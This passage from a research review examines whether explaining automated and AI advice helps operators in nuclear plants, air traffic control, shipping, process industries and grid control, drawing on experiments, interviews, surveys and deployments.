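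In the first experiment, the system reported which equipment had failed, and operators' ratings of their own situation awareness didn't improve. In the second, it also gave the reason for the failure, and the ratings rose. This is the closest the Halden results come to showing that giving reasons helps. But this compares two separate experiments, and van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the rating scale may measure operators' confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. In another study they reviewed, transparency improved scores on direct questions about the situation but not on this scale.

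An earlier paper, *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002), appears to describe the same two experiments but reports less success in the first. In both, licensed operators dealt with two types of automation malfunction. The researchers found no clear effect on the joint performance of operators and automation in the first experiment, but learned from it what to change in the display. They found a clear effect in the second. The two papers may differ because they used different measures. Either way, the evidence is firmer for the second experiment.

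In the third experiment, automation took over the procedures for running the whole plant. The crew monitored it and stepped in when something interrupted it. Separate displays showed which part of a sequence it was carrying out, what it would do next, any alerts, and what it had done so far. The results were much worse:

| Measure | Experiments 1 and 2: automation of components | Experiment 3: automation of procedures |
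|---|---|---|
| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Noticing deviations in the plant | Better | Worse |
| Achieving goals | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference in the first, better in the second | No difference |

Crews with the extra displays also verified less of the information from the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators lacked the capacity to monitor both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. Skraaning and colleagues cite this work as evidence that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks.

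That account is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because too many things changed at once. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe a "complicated experiment" from 2009 that matches the third one, in which automation took a plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power. Besides transparency, the researchers varied the staffing of multiple reactor units, the overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios. The operators had also never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant.

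The researchers looked for evidence that crews had lost track of the process. They narrowed their records to 17 probable cases and had experts examine each. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the performance loss they had expected from so much automation was absent. This is slight evidence against the idea that crews had stopped paying attention, and makes the separate displays a more likely cause.

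A better test would put the same information about the automation into the displays that crews already use to watch the plant, and give crews weeks to get used to it. Until someone runs that test, it is reasonable for designers to follow Skraaning and Jamieson's advice and be cautious about assuming that transparency helps with automation that acts as an agent. An AI controller that only sets one valve may be closer to the components in the first two experiments, where the information was easier to take in.

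### A French trial with air traffic controllers

The Halden displays mostly showed what the automation was doing. A trial at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse tested displays designed to justify specific advice. Hurter, Degas and colleagues published the first analysis in 2024, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*.

The participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to begin work in control centers. The experts had an average of 15 years of operational experience. Both groups had to resolve conflicts, in which two or more aircraft would come too close to each other at cruising altitude.

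The advice came from a genetic algorithm, a search method modeled on natural selection. It starts with many candidate solutions, each a set of flight paths, and scores them by how long any conflict lasts, how far the aircraft fly and how many turns they make. It then keeps mostly the best, alters and combines them, and scores the results again. After many rounds, it proposes the best solution it has found. There is no chain of reasoning to report, so the researchers explained each proposal by showing some of what the search had explored.

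Participants saw proposals in three forms:

- **Bare solution:** the new flight paths, the instructions to give and their order, and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- **Heat map:** the same solution, with green areas where the search had found safe paths and red areas where it had found conflicts. A controller could see whether an aircraft might turn left instead of right, and how long the turn could wait.
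- **Storyboard:** a sequence of pictures showing the solution step by step, sometimes with a less efficient alternative, and a picture of what to do if the controller waited as long as possible.

For each conflict, participants watched the traffic for 45 seconds, then studied the proposal for up to a minute. They drew the solution they would use and answered questions. The order of the displays varied between participants, so practice or fatigue shouldn't have favored any one display.

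The explanations did not make the proposals easier to understand. Hurter and colleagues asked participants whether the solution was easy to understand and whether they understood why the system had generated it. On the combined answers, the bare solution scored significantly higher than the storyboard (p = .030), and the heat map did not differ significantly from either. The bare solution gave no reasons, but controllers know why aircraft have to turn and could probably supply a reason themselves. Self-ratings can't show whether that reason matched the algorithm's.

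Trust did not differ significantly between the three displays, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. With 21 people, a comparison like this has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about two-thirds of a standard deviation or larger. Students trusted the advice more than experts did (p = .009), whichever display they saw.

### Two analyses of the same trial

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, analyzed the trial again and came to a much more favorable view of explanations. They left out the storyboard and compared only the bare solution and the heat map. On one outcome, the two papers contradict each other:

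| | Hurter and colleagues | Cartocci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Displays compared | Bare solution, heat map, storyboard | Bare solution, heat map |
| Liking the display and wanting to use it | Higher with the bare solution (p = .033) | Higher with the heat map (p = .048) |
| Experts and students | Experts favored the bare solution over the heat map (p = .021); students showed no significant preference | The effect did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .427) |

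Both papers combine the same two questions, which asked whether participants would like to use the tool in future and whether they liked the interface. Leaving out the storyboard could change whether the difference between the other two displays was significant, but it couldn't reverse which one had the higher average, so it can't explain the conflict. Either one paper reports the difference in the wrong direction, or the two used different data in some way that neither explains.

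The interviews support the first analysis. All 11 experts said they preferred the bare solution. Of the ten students, six chose it for future use, three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard, although students praised how the heat map looked. Cartocci and colleagues also report that experts favored the bare solution. Their statistics suggest that the heat map increased willingness about equally in both groups, which would mean that experts gave higher ratings to a display they then rejected in the interviews.

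Cartocci and colleagues state which of the two displays was rated higher but don't give the average ratings, and their test statistic shows only that the ratings differed. Hurter and colleagues give averages, but these fit nine respondents better than 21, so their statistical tests are safer to rely on. The project's data are public, so another researcher could probably settle the question quickly. For now, the evidence better supports the reading that most participants, and all of the experts, preferred the advice without an explanation.

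The second analysis also reports that the heat map reduced mental workload (p = .034). The measure came from electrodes on the scalp:

workload = theta activity at the front of the head / alpha activity toward the back

Theta and alpha are slow rhythms in the brain's electrical activity. Theta tends to rise with mental effort and alpha tends to fall, so the theta-to-alpha ratio should rise when people work harder. The choice of display accounted for only 1.6% of all the variation in the scores, most of which was between people, but it accounted for about 22% of the variation within each person's scores.

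There are still reasons to doubt that the heat map would make a controller's job easier. Cartocci and colleagues tested the display's effect on four outcomes. A standard correction for four tests would require p to be below .0125, and neither the workload result nor the willingness result meets this. Without the interviews, Hurter and colleagues' result (p = .033) would be open to the same objection. Participants also had up to a minute to study a single conflict, with no other traffic to manage. In the interviews, most controllers expected that checking explained proposals would take more time and could increase their workload in real operations. Both findings could be right, since the heat map may be easy to look at but still take time that a controller doesn't have.

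A second brain measure compared activity on the left and right sides of the forehead as a sign of whether people felt drawn to a display or wanted to withdraw from it. In the first analysis, experts tended to be more drawn to the storyboard than to the bare solution, though the difference wasn't significant (p = .088) and they rated the storyboard as much less acceptable. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the storyboard appealed to experts' instincts, but that longer reflection made them doubt its usefulness. People may also feel drawn to something because it is new. Operators' considered judgment about whether a display would work on shift seems a better basis for choosing one than this measure.

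### Why the experts preferred less

Experts said they chose the bare solution because it was quick to read and resembled tools they already used. Controllers warned that the heat map could cover important information on the radar, and that the storyboard contained so much that they might focus on one conflict and overlook the rest of the traffic.

The interviews also suggest that explanations can rarely help during live control. Most participants saw little use for AI advice on conflicts between only two aircraft, because they could solve those themselves. They were more open to advice on complicated conflicts, but they had the least time to study an explanation in those cases. Many wanted the tools to be available on demand.

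The heat map did have one advantage over a bare solution. It showed a whole region of safe paths, so a controller could choose a different one to account for something the algorithm hadn't considered, such as turbulence. Miller expects this benefit from evaluative AI, and some participants mentioned it without being prompted by any theory, though they also said that using the map this way takes time.

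Many participants thought richer explanations belonged in training. Trainees could use them to learn how the algorithm works and where its solutions differ from their own, then use simpler displays on duty. Two controllers warned against starting too early, because trainees might copy the algorithm before developing their own strategies.

This idea fits what the experts said about trust. They weren't confident with any of the displays, and several said they would need more information about the algorithm and training on it before they would trust it. A heat map of one conflict doesn't provide that. In Lee and See's terms, they wanted to know about the system's process in general, and expected to learn about it in briefings, training and debriefings. They considered trust necessary for using the system in operations, which agrees with part of the claim this report is testing, but they didn't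 expect trust to come from an explanation attached to each output.

Some also saw a risk that controllers who trusted the tool would carry out its suggestions without checking them and gradually lose skill and vigilance.

### Advice that matches the controller's own strategy

Experts tended to work out their own solution and then ask whether the system's was better. The two often differed in a predictable way. The algorithm generally moved few aircraft, while experienced controllers sometimes moved several so that no single flight had to take a long detour. This disagreement was about what counts as a good solution, so showing controllers more of the algorithm's search wouldn't have resolved it.

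Instead of explaining unfamiliar advice, a system can give advice that operators would have thought of themselves, which researchers call strategic conformance. Controllers' strategies are regular enough to make this approach feasible. Hurter and colleagues cite a study of controllers in seven countries, who largely agreed on how to resolve conflicts. The controllers followed formal rules and general principles, such as solving easy conflicts first, and considered circumstances such as an aircraft's type and destination. They also had a list of eleven things never to do, such as resolving a conflict by changing an aircraft's speed. One participant in the French trial suggested a system that would also adapt to each controller's personal style.

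Van de Merwe and colleagues report in their review that matching advice to operators' strategies seems to increase acceptance and shorten response times. This matching might also reduce the need for explanations, since people rarely ask why a system did what they expected.

However, acceptance is a poor measure of success here. Suppose a controller and an AI system each miss one conflict in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same conflict only once in 10,000. If the system has learned all of the controller's blind spots, both will miss the same one in 100, and no disagreement will alert the controller. Designers could reduce this risk by matching controllers' preferences only when choosing among safe solutions, and keeping conflict detection independent.

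Disagreement also has drawbacks. In the French trial, participants said that a proposal unlike their own made them think twice or doubt their solution, and students said this most often. That doubt is useful when the system is right, but it may lead a less experienced controller to give up a good plan when the system is wrong. One controller was reluctant to accept any solution that wasn't his own, because he might be unable to recover quickly if it failed. That is a good reason for caution even when the advice is correct, since the controller still has to manage whatever happens next.

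### The SAT model

Designers who want to make automation transparent need to decide what to show. The best-known guide is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2014 at the US Army Research Laboratory. It divides information about an automated agent into three levels, each of which adds to the one before. For the reactor's cooling valve, they might be:

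- **Level 1, what the agent is doing and its goal:** "Opening the valve to 65% to hold 80 degrees."
- **Level 2, why:** "The feed flow has risen by a tenth."
- **Level 3, what it expects, and how sure it is:** "81 degrees in five minutes, give or take two degrees."

The model follows the three parts of situation awareness: perceiving a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. If the model is right, adding levels should improve operators' awareness and performance.

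Skraaning and colleagues examined attempts to validate the model and found inconsistent results. Performance sometimes improved from one level to the next as predicted, but not always. Evidence for an effect on trust was occasionally strong and sometimes limited to particular parts of an experiment. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and those on situation awareness were small or absent. Part of the problem is that researchers disagree about which information belongs at which level, so two displays described as Level 2 may have little in common. Skraaning and colleagues also want experiments to include a baseline without the model's displays, and they consider it premature to treat the model as validated.

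In one of these experiments, people supervised a simple robot that reported an obstacle and the turn it would make. For some participants, the robot added that it was turning to avoid a collision. This explanation didn't improve situation awareness or performance, but it increased workload, mainly on a scale for physical demand. The researchers thought that participants were counting the effort of reading. Anyone watching a robot approach an obstacle already knows why it turns, so the explanation took time to read without adding useful information.

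Designers can still use the levels as a checklist to see whether the reactor's screen shows the controller's goal, reasons and forecast. But they can't tell from the model which of these an operator needs at 03:10, and showing all three could cause the same problem as in the third Halden experiment.

### Reviews of automation transparency

Transparency looks more helpful in the wider literature than it did in the French trial. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 studies, eight of which used the SAT model, and grouped them by what people had to do. When people judged proposals from automation, three studies found that transparency made their decisions more accurate, one found no effect, and none found higher workload. When people supervised automation and could take over, the results were moderately positive, apart from the third Halden experiment and the robot study. When people only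 monitored automation, the results showed no clear pattern.

The finding on proposals is encouraging because it includes better rejection of wrong ones, which persuasion alone wouldn't produce.

However, few of these studies involved professional operators. Twelve of the 17 used people without expertise in the task, typically students or local volunteers. Four used experts by the review's definition, but in two of those the experts were car drivers. Of the other two, one used the licensed nuclear crews and one used airline pilots, who acted as ground operators checking a planner's suggestions for diverting aircraft to other airports. The pilots verified the proposed plans less when transparency was higher. This saved time if the display had already answered their questions, but would make a wrong diversion easier to miss if it had only reassured them.

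*Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of people's compliance with automation, summarizes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues. Sargent and colleagues found that transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation, moderately improved their speed, and increased their situation awareness. Transparency also made people depend more on the automation, which may account for some of the gain in accuracy, as it did in the drone experiment. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that more transparency typically makes people's use of automation more accurate but can bias them toward agreeing with its advice.

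The benefits may also shrink when the situation keeps changing. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* tested an automated aid in a dynamic task and found that transparency made no significant difference to any measure of performance. People did better with the aid than without it, but worse than the aid alone. When the researchers suddenly removed the aid, people showed little sign of having learned to do the task themselves. Conditions in a control room also change, so this result may be more relevant to the reactor than results from static tasks.

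Ship navigation is one of the few other fields in which studies have used professional participants. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret information from a system designed to avoid collisions and groundings. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites this experiment and several others as evidence that transparency generally improves experts' performance, but advises care when decisions are urgent, as they can be at sea. It also counts the Halden work as favorable, although only two of the three Halden experiments were.

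In the same paper, telling participants how confident the automation was did not help them use it more accurately. The participants were novices managing simulated vehicles, so the result may not apply to control rooms. But together with the mixed results from the puzzle and logic experiments, it suggests that a confidence figure helps only if it is noticeably lower when the system is wrong.

Research on levels of automation gives another reason not to rely on averages from students. Human-factors researchers have long believed that more automation improves routine work but makes people perform worse when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, re-examined a meta-analysis of 18 studies that supported this belief. Only four had participants other than students. In those four, and in a Halden experiment with licensed operators,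 they found little evidence of the pattern. Results about transparency could also differ with professional operators, in either direction.

### Practice and wrong advice

Both the French trial and the third Halden experiment recorded people's reactions to something new. The controllers had years of experience with displays like the bare solution, but only a briefing and a warm-up problem with the heat map. After a month, they might read a heat map in five seconds, or they might have stopped looking at it. Hurter and colleagues acknowledge that limited training may have reduced experts' confidence in all three displays.

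The larger gap is that neither analysis of the French trial describes giving controllers deliberately bad advice, and most controllers thought the system's solutions were good. Cartocci and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no data on the speed, accuracy or errors of participants' decisions. The trial can therefore show which display people liked, but not whether their trust was warranted. The earlier Halden experiments are more informative on this point because their automation malfunctioned.

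A realistic test would need to include systemic failures, in which the automation may work exactly as designed. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, distinguishes these from elementary failures, such as a programming error or a loss of power. In a systemic failure, the automation may receive wrong readings from a faulty sensor, continue toward its goal without detecting that a pump has failed, or operate outside the conditions it was built for. Two of the possible causes at the chemical reactor, the drifting thermometer and the unfamiliar feed, are systemic failures, which even a faithful explanation may not reveal. Halden researchers have begun small simulator studies of such failures, with one operator at a time, and plan to test ways of helping operators handle them.

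Such tests need many decisions but not hundreds of operators. Suppose operators catch half of all wrong outputs with the current display and would catch three-quarters with a better one. Researchers would need about 58 wrong outputs with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and somewhat more or fewer depending on how much operators differ. Twelve operators could reach that number if each faced five wrong outputs with each display. If only one output in 20 was wrong, so that operators didn't come to expect errors, each operator would have to judge 200 outputs. That would take several shifts in a simulator, which would also give them the practice that the French controllers lacked.

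## Surveys and interviews on what operators want explained

The experts in the French trial preferred advice without an explanation. Fennedy and colleagues asked eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries whether they wanted explanations at all. The controllers had an average of 7.8 years of experience, and each session lasted between two and three and a half hours.

### Eleven reasons to ask why

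The controllers imagined managing a busy sector in which an AI system had detected a conflict. It advised turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. The interviewers then went through 11 goals that an explanation might serve, and for each one the controllers said whether they would need an explanation. The answers for nine of the goals were:

| Goal | Wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterward | 8 of 8 |
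| Telling a supervisor why the action was safest | 7 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 |
| Finding out why it treated two similar conflicts differently | 6 |
| Resolving a disagreement with it | 4 |
| Improving its advice | 4 |
| Balancing several objectives | 4 |
| Deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar system | 3, two of them only on demand |
| Following advice that matches their own plan | 1, only on demand |

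The other two goals were checking that the advice was safe and detecting bias, such as a tendency to deal with higher aircraft first. Controllers expressed a strong need for explanations for these goals as well.

Demand was greatest for the goals the controllers ranked as least important, reports and talks with supervisors, which had median ranks of 9.25 and 9.5. Safety ranked first, with a median of 1.5. One controller called the bottom two "more suited for managers". With so few participants, the differences in ranking weren't statistically significant (p = .098). The small sample also makes the middle of the table uncertain, since four out of eight is compatible with anything from 16% to 84% of all controllers.

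For reports, the controllers also wanted a different kind of explanation, one that would help them justify their own decisions. Two hoped the AI could word a report in a way that protected them, and two insisted that the report include their own point of view. This may be a good use of AI, but it comes too late to help anyone decide whether to follow the AI's advice.

The controllers' answers fit poorly with the view that explanations create trust. Five of the eight controllers saw no need for an explanation when they doubted a new system, and one said that a person who distrusts the AI will also be skeptical of its explanations. Fennedy and colleagues still say that explanations build trust, but they add that an AI system has to earn trust by performing consistently, which fits the answers better.

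The eight controllers were divided on whether explanations were useful when the AI's advice differed from their own plan. One said that after rejecting advice he had no use for the reasons behind it. Another said an explanation could completely change his decision, because the AI might have noticed something he had missed. In that situation, an explanation could prevent an accident, since the controller would otherwise override a correct output. When the advice matched their own plan, all eight would accept it and hardly any wanted reasons. An earlier European project, MAHALO, similarly found that controllers' responses depended on how closely the advice matched their own solutions, but not on how much the display revealed.

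### Judging an agent as a colleague

People interviewed about a hypothetical system have to imagine much of how it would behave. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) instead had controllers watch two AI agents run a simulated sector and comment aloud. Hawk followed rules, while Falcon optimized the plans of many aircraft together. After talking with controllers, the researchers decided to display the other aircraft that constrained each decision, along with the agent's plans if it had any.

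From this display, the controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious. Hawk had treated one aircraft as a constraint because a faster one might catch up with a slower one, but the gap was closing at only 12 knots, which one controller called "basically nothing". At that speed, the faster aircraft takes 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles, the minimum horizontal separation.

The controllers found Falcon's complete plans useful but "a lot to interpret". Seeing an agent's reasons did not make them trust it. They judged it by the standards of good controlling, and one described becoming steadily more negative about an agent that repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. The findings are preliminary, but they show that explanations can help controllers distrust an agent when they have good reason to.

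### A collision-avoidance assistant at sea

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed maritime professionals and students online. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch, who are in charge of the bridge during their shift. Respondents assessed still images of close encounters between ships, first without help and then with an AI assistant's decision and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it.

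Participants generally found the assistant's output easy to understand. Their trust was cautious, with a median response on a five-point scale of neutral for favorable statements about the assistant and mild disagreement for unfavorable ones. Trust was almost identical for a simple encounter and for crowded waters (p = .936). Few said that seeing the assistant had changed what they intended to do.

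That last result is weak evidence about the explanations. The assistant was always right, and the participants' own decisions mostly matched the expected ones, so they had little reason to change their minds. Everyone also saw the explanations before rating their trust, so the survey can't show whether the explanations raised that trust. The questions about explanation quality didn't all measure the same thing, as their low consistency showed (about 0.6, compared with over 0.9 for the trust questions).

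The written comments are more useful. Participants worried about failed sensors, jammed or falsified GPS signals, and encounters in quick succession. Scores for speed and rudder wouldn't reveal any of these problems. An officer checking the ship's position would learn more from a comparison of GPS with radar.

### Operators in mills and power plants

Plant operators have similar priorities. The EXPLAIN Project, a collaboration of 15 partners that ran from 2022 to 2025, produced the guidebook *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*. The project team translated requirements into questions an operator might ask. For a German power plant, these included "Has it happened before?", "Where is the anomaly coming from?" and what the signal should have looked like.

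The plant's operators rated the display showing an anomaly's source as most helpful, because they could use it to direct a colleague to the right piece of equipment. Most also liked seeing the actual signal beside the normal one, a comparison they otherwise had to make by hand. They wanted the dashboard on demand and the AI to raise alerts but never to act. Their answers therefore apply best to advisory systems.

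At a mining company, operators found an overview of sensor readings more useful than a list of the available prediction models. According to the guidebook, operators tend to start discussing the process during evaluations, and researchers should steer them back to the model's output. But these digressions may be evidence of which subject the operators think matters.

For *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025) interviewed and observed ten control room operators during shifts at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. Most of the operators knew nothing about how machine-learning models work. When a reading deviated from normal, they plotted up to the last eight hours of related readings. If the cause wasn't obvious, they looked back weeks, months or even a year for a similar situation to see what had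 worked.

The researchers then built an explanation around this habit. Their model forecasts how much lignin, the substance that binds wood fibers, remains in the pulp. If the forecast is outside the target range, the screen shows the five most similar past cases that ended within that range. These counterfactuals come from the plant's own records, so they show only conditions that can occur. Five operators who tried the prototype preferred the past cases combined with scores for each input's importance. However, they struggled to tell how similar the past cases were to the current one, and a remedy from a superficially similar case could be wrong.

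### What the questions require

Operators' stated needs can be sorted by the question behind them. The last column shows how much an operator has to learn about the model to get an answer:

| Question | What people asked for | What it requires about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | The aircraft or sensors behind it | Which inputs mattered |
| Why not my plan? | A comparison of the two plans, or of two similar conflicts | Its objective, and which difference changed its output |
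| What happens next? | The system's next moves and the result of accepting them | Its planned actions |
| When does it fail? | Warnings of bad inputs, unfamiliar conditions and when to take over | Its tested limits and the range of its training data |
| How sure is it? | A range or safety margin | How large its errors have been |
| Has this happened before? | Similar cases and what worked | Nothing |

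None of these answers requires an operator to understand a network's weights or architecture. In a review of 236 articles, Theis and colleagues found that people who use AI to do another job only occasionally want statistical details of the model. In one example from the review, developers and engineers of an autonomous vessel needed information about its models and training data, while its operators and crew needed to know its current state, its planned actions, the limits of its authority and when to intervene.

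Inspectors in electronics manufacturing told the EXPLAIN team that they needed to know who had labeled the training data, who had developed the model and when it was last updated. A short document or a training session could cover this, since the answers don't change from one output to the next.

Operators may not need to see inside the model, but engineers still have to do so to answer some of these questions correctly. A screen could list the aircraft that a sensible controller would consider relevant, whether or not the agent had used them. That list would look better than Hawk's but would have hidden Hawk's mistake.

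People also ask for some answers they find hard to use. The EXPLAIN team recommends showing how uncertain a prediction is, but participants in its evaluation varied in how well they understood the shaded band that showed the uncertainty. Theis and colleagues report that most people struggle with uncertain information. A safety margin in familiar units, such as "at least seven miles apart", may be easier to use than a probability.

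### When operators want the answers

Fennedy's controllers wanted very little explanation during live traffic. They suggested a "Why?" button that would highlight the relevant aircraft, a preview of what would happen if they accepted the advice, and a few keywords instead of full sentences. They also wanted to be able to turn explanations off. One wanted any explanation to arrive at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert, which is more time than the reactor's operator has in total.

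Questions about the system's general logic can wait. Two controllers said that learning from the AI, or finding out why it had treated similar conflicts differently, mattered more after a shift than during one. For these reviews, they wanted to see pictures and the surrounding traffic, perhaps attached to a radar recording.

All eight remembered explanations as very important in their training. Instructors would pause a simulator and point at the radar screen, and trainees could ask questions right away. Some trainees held back from asking for fear of looking foolish, a problem that software might reduce. But these explanations came from experienced people and were about how to control traffic, so they aren't evidence that explanations of a model would teach trainees as well.

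Emergencies are the least studied of these moments. The interviews took place in calm conditions, and the mariners looked at still images. Theis and colleagues recommend giving information at less demanding times, when there are no conflicts. That advice suits questions about limits and past failures, which operators can study beforehand. During an emergency, the most urgent questions are probably what happens next and whether to take over.

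### Experienced and new operators

Experienced operators mostly want to check a judgment they have already formed. Expert workers in *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of AI in several roles at work, wanted brief signals that could support or challenge their view. One wanted AI that looks for bleeding on medical scans to warn users when poor images or unfamiliar data might limit its performance. The EXPLAIN team describes a similar split in plants, where experts want to verify an alarm quickly, while newer operators want guidance on what to do about it.

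Designers who consult only experts could therefore miss what beginners need. One controller in Fennedy's study said that after a certain stage, it becomes very difficult to explain the work from a beginner's perspective, and compared this to explaining how to walk.

Giving beginners more guidance is risky because they are the least able to notice when the guidance is wrong. In the maritime survey, some participants expected the assistant to give young officers confidence, while others feared that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic themselves. Trust didn't differ significantly with time at sea, but some groups had fewer than ten people, so the survey could easily have missed a difference.

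### What stated preferences can show

Mević and Krivić (2026), in *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, asked four process engineers at the chipmaker Infineon whether they would like to know how AI systems make decisions. All four considered explainability essential, but few people would say no to such a question. The engineers might answer differently if every explanation took them away from a live process for 20 seconds. A simulator with a "Why?" button would give better evidence, because researchers could count how often operators pressed it as the workload rose.

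An operator's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor measure of whether they will catch errors. The EXPLAIN guidebook reprints a widely used satisfaction questionnaire in which people rate nine statements, such as that an explanation was easy to understand, complete and useful. An operator could agree with all nine and still overlook a thermometer whose readings have drifted.

This weakness is common in research on control rooms. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) analyzed 25 studies in depth. Only seven dealt with explainability, and only 11 involved users in assessing the system. The questions to users included how they would rate "the level of explainability".

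The explanations people want may make their decisions worse. According to the EXPLAIN team, operators think about a process in terms of cause and effect and find it hard to use scores based on correlations. But Theis and colleagues cite evidence that causal information helps people in unfamiliar situations but can make those with experience less confident and less accurate. They also report that people more readily accept a system if friends or colleagues trust it, which a designer could use to increase acceptance of a bad controller as easily as a good one.

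Preferences are better evidence about relevance, because operators know which facts they can act on. Fennedy and colleagues describe an earlier project that used three programs, including SHAP and LIME, to explain predicted take-off delays to controllers. The controllers criticized all three because the highlighted factors had little operational relevance. A deletion test might have confirmed that every factor affected the prediction, but that would not have made the factors useful to the controllers.

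## Systems in service: deployments and accidents

Survey respondents are mostly judging systems they have never worked with. Systems in service provide stronger evidence because someone chose to switch them on and operators had to run a process alongside them. The record is skewed, though, because companies write about the controllers that worked and official inquiries examine the automation that killed people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that many papers labeled "real-world" report only results from simulators or historical data. Nobody can calculate a success rate from this record, but it shows what operators knew about each system and what they could do when it behaved strangely.

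### Remedies for an overloaded grid

Operators at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands, use a tool called GridOptions to plan for overloaded lines. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covered part of the 110-kilovolt grid where new solar parks had created unfamiliar flows. Operators can often relieve a line there by opening a busbar coupler, a switch inside a substation, so that power takes a different route. This costs almost nothing, whereas paying power plants to change their output is expensive. But operators have to choose settings for nine substations for each hour of the next day, and there are far too many combinations to examine by hand.

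GridOptions first calculates the flows for every permitted grid layout in every hour, including the flows if any single component failed. It keeps the layouts that stay within limits and searches for day-long plans that balance low flows against few switching actions. It then selects 20 to 30 of these plans that differ from one another and recalculates their flows in the simulator that operators use in their daily work.

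For each plan and each hour, a table shows the operators the highest loading on any line and how many substations they would have to change. Yellow and red mark the hours that exceed warning levels. The operators can also view the flow on each line or a drawing of the switches in each substation. The screens show what each plan would do to the grid, but not how the search found it. The operators make the choice and carry out every action. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, call this a form of evaluative AI.

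In the first deployment, the designers used a fixed shortlist of plans, although they could have offered new ones every day. They did this partly because of computing time and partly because operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can apply it, so a new set each day could overload them. TenneT planned to update the list about once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. Most of the explaining therefore happened outside the shift, when people had time for it.

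Operators also gave explanations to engineers. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues, 2026), researchers from TenneT and the grid company Elia showed proposed layouts to operators and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. The researchers turned the answers into constraints for the optimizer. Operators may then never see layouts they would have rejected for those reasons, and so need no explanation of them.

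All eight GridOptions users, who were senior operators, took part in the 2025 evaluation. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four finished without help, two asked only about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The trust score was 69.2 out of 100, which the researchers call moderate. The questionnaire asked about confidence in AI decision tools in general and willingness to use one daily, so the score doesn't measure how far operators trusted GridOptions' own plans.

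The other scores, 0 for workload and 91.7 for usability, look better than they are because only three operators gave them, and the researchers had picked two of the three for doing so well on the tasks. None of the tests included a poor recommendation, so the evaluation can't show whether operators would catch a bad plan. It does show that they can find their way around the tool, and that TenneT could put it into service with moderate trust and users who had little experience of AI.

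Operators would probably have a fair chance of noticing a fault in a plan, because they can inspect its flows and have all evening to do it. A missing plan is harder to notice. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) found every best trade-off for a highly congested day on the Dutch grid, within fixed limits on switching. An evolutionary search they tested for comparison missed some plans that removed the overloads with little switching. They didn't compare their results with those of GridOptions, which uses a different search, but any tool that offers a selection of plans could also miss good ones.

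### From advice to direct control at a chemical plant

A controller at ENEOS Materials, a Japanese synthetic-rubber company, is much more like the one in the reactor scene. The company's plant in Yokkaichi uses a distillation column to purify butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Conventional controllers couldn't keep the column's liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. A reinforcement-learning controller from the automation company Yokogawa now sets both valves.

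Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored, reports a talk by an ENEOS manager, Yoshiro Sakura, on how the plant extended the controller's authority:

| Stage | Who set the valves | What the staff could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator built from plant data | The controller, on a simulated column | Whether its moves looked safe, made sense to engineers and saved energy |
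| Six months of advice | Operators, who typed in the settings they accepted | How the real column responded to its moves |
| 35 days in early 2022 | The controller, within fixed limits | Whether it could run without anyone taking over |
| Routine service | The controller, within fixed limits | How it coped with changing seasons, feedstock and maintenance |

In the first stage, engineers sent the controller back for more training if they found its behavior hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear. As in Weld and Bansal's pneumonia case, these explanations were for specialists. For the later stages, Sakura credits the long review period with helping operators understand and trust the controller. Neither his account nor Yokogawa's mentions a screen that showed the reasons for individual valve movements.

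The controller was given authority before operators fully trusted it. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that during the 35 days several operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They evidently left it running, since the period passed without a manual takeover, and the same person says they now feel comfortable with it. Staff also say they have gained know-how from watching it.

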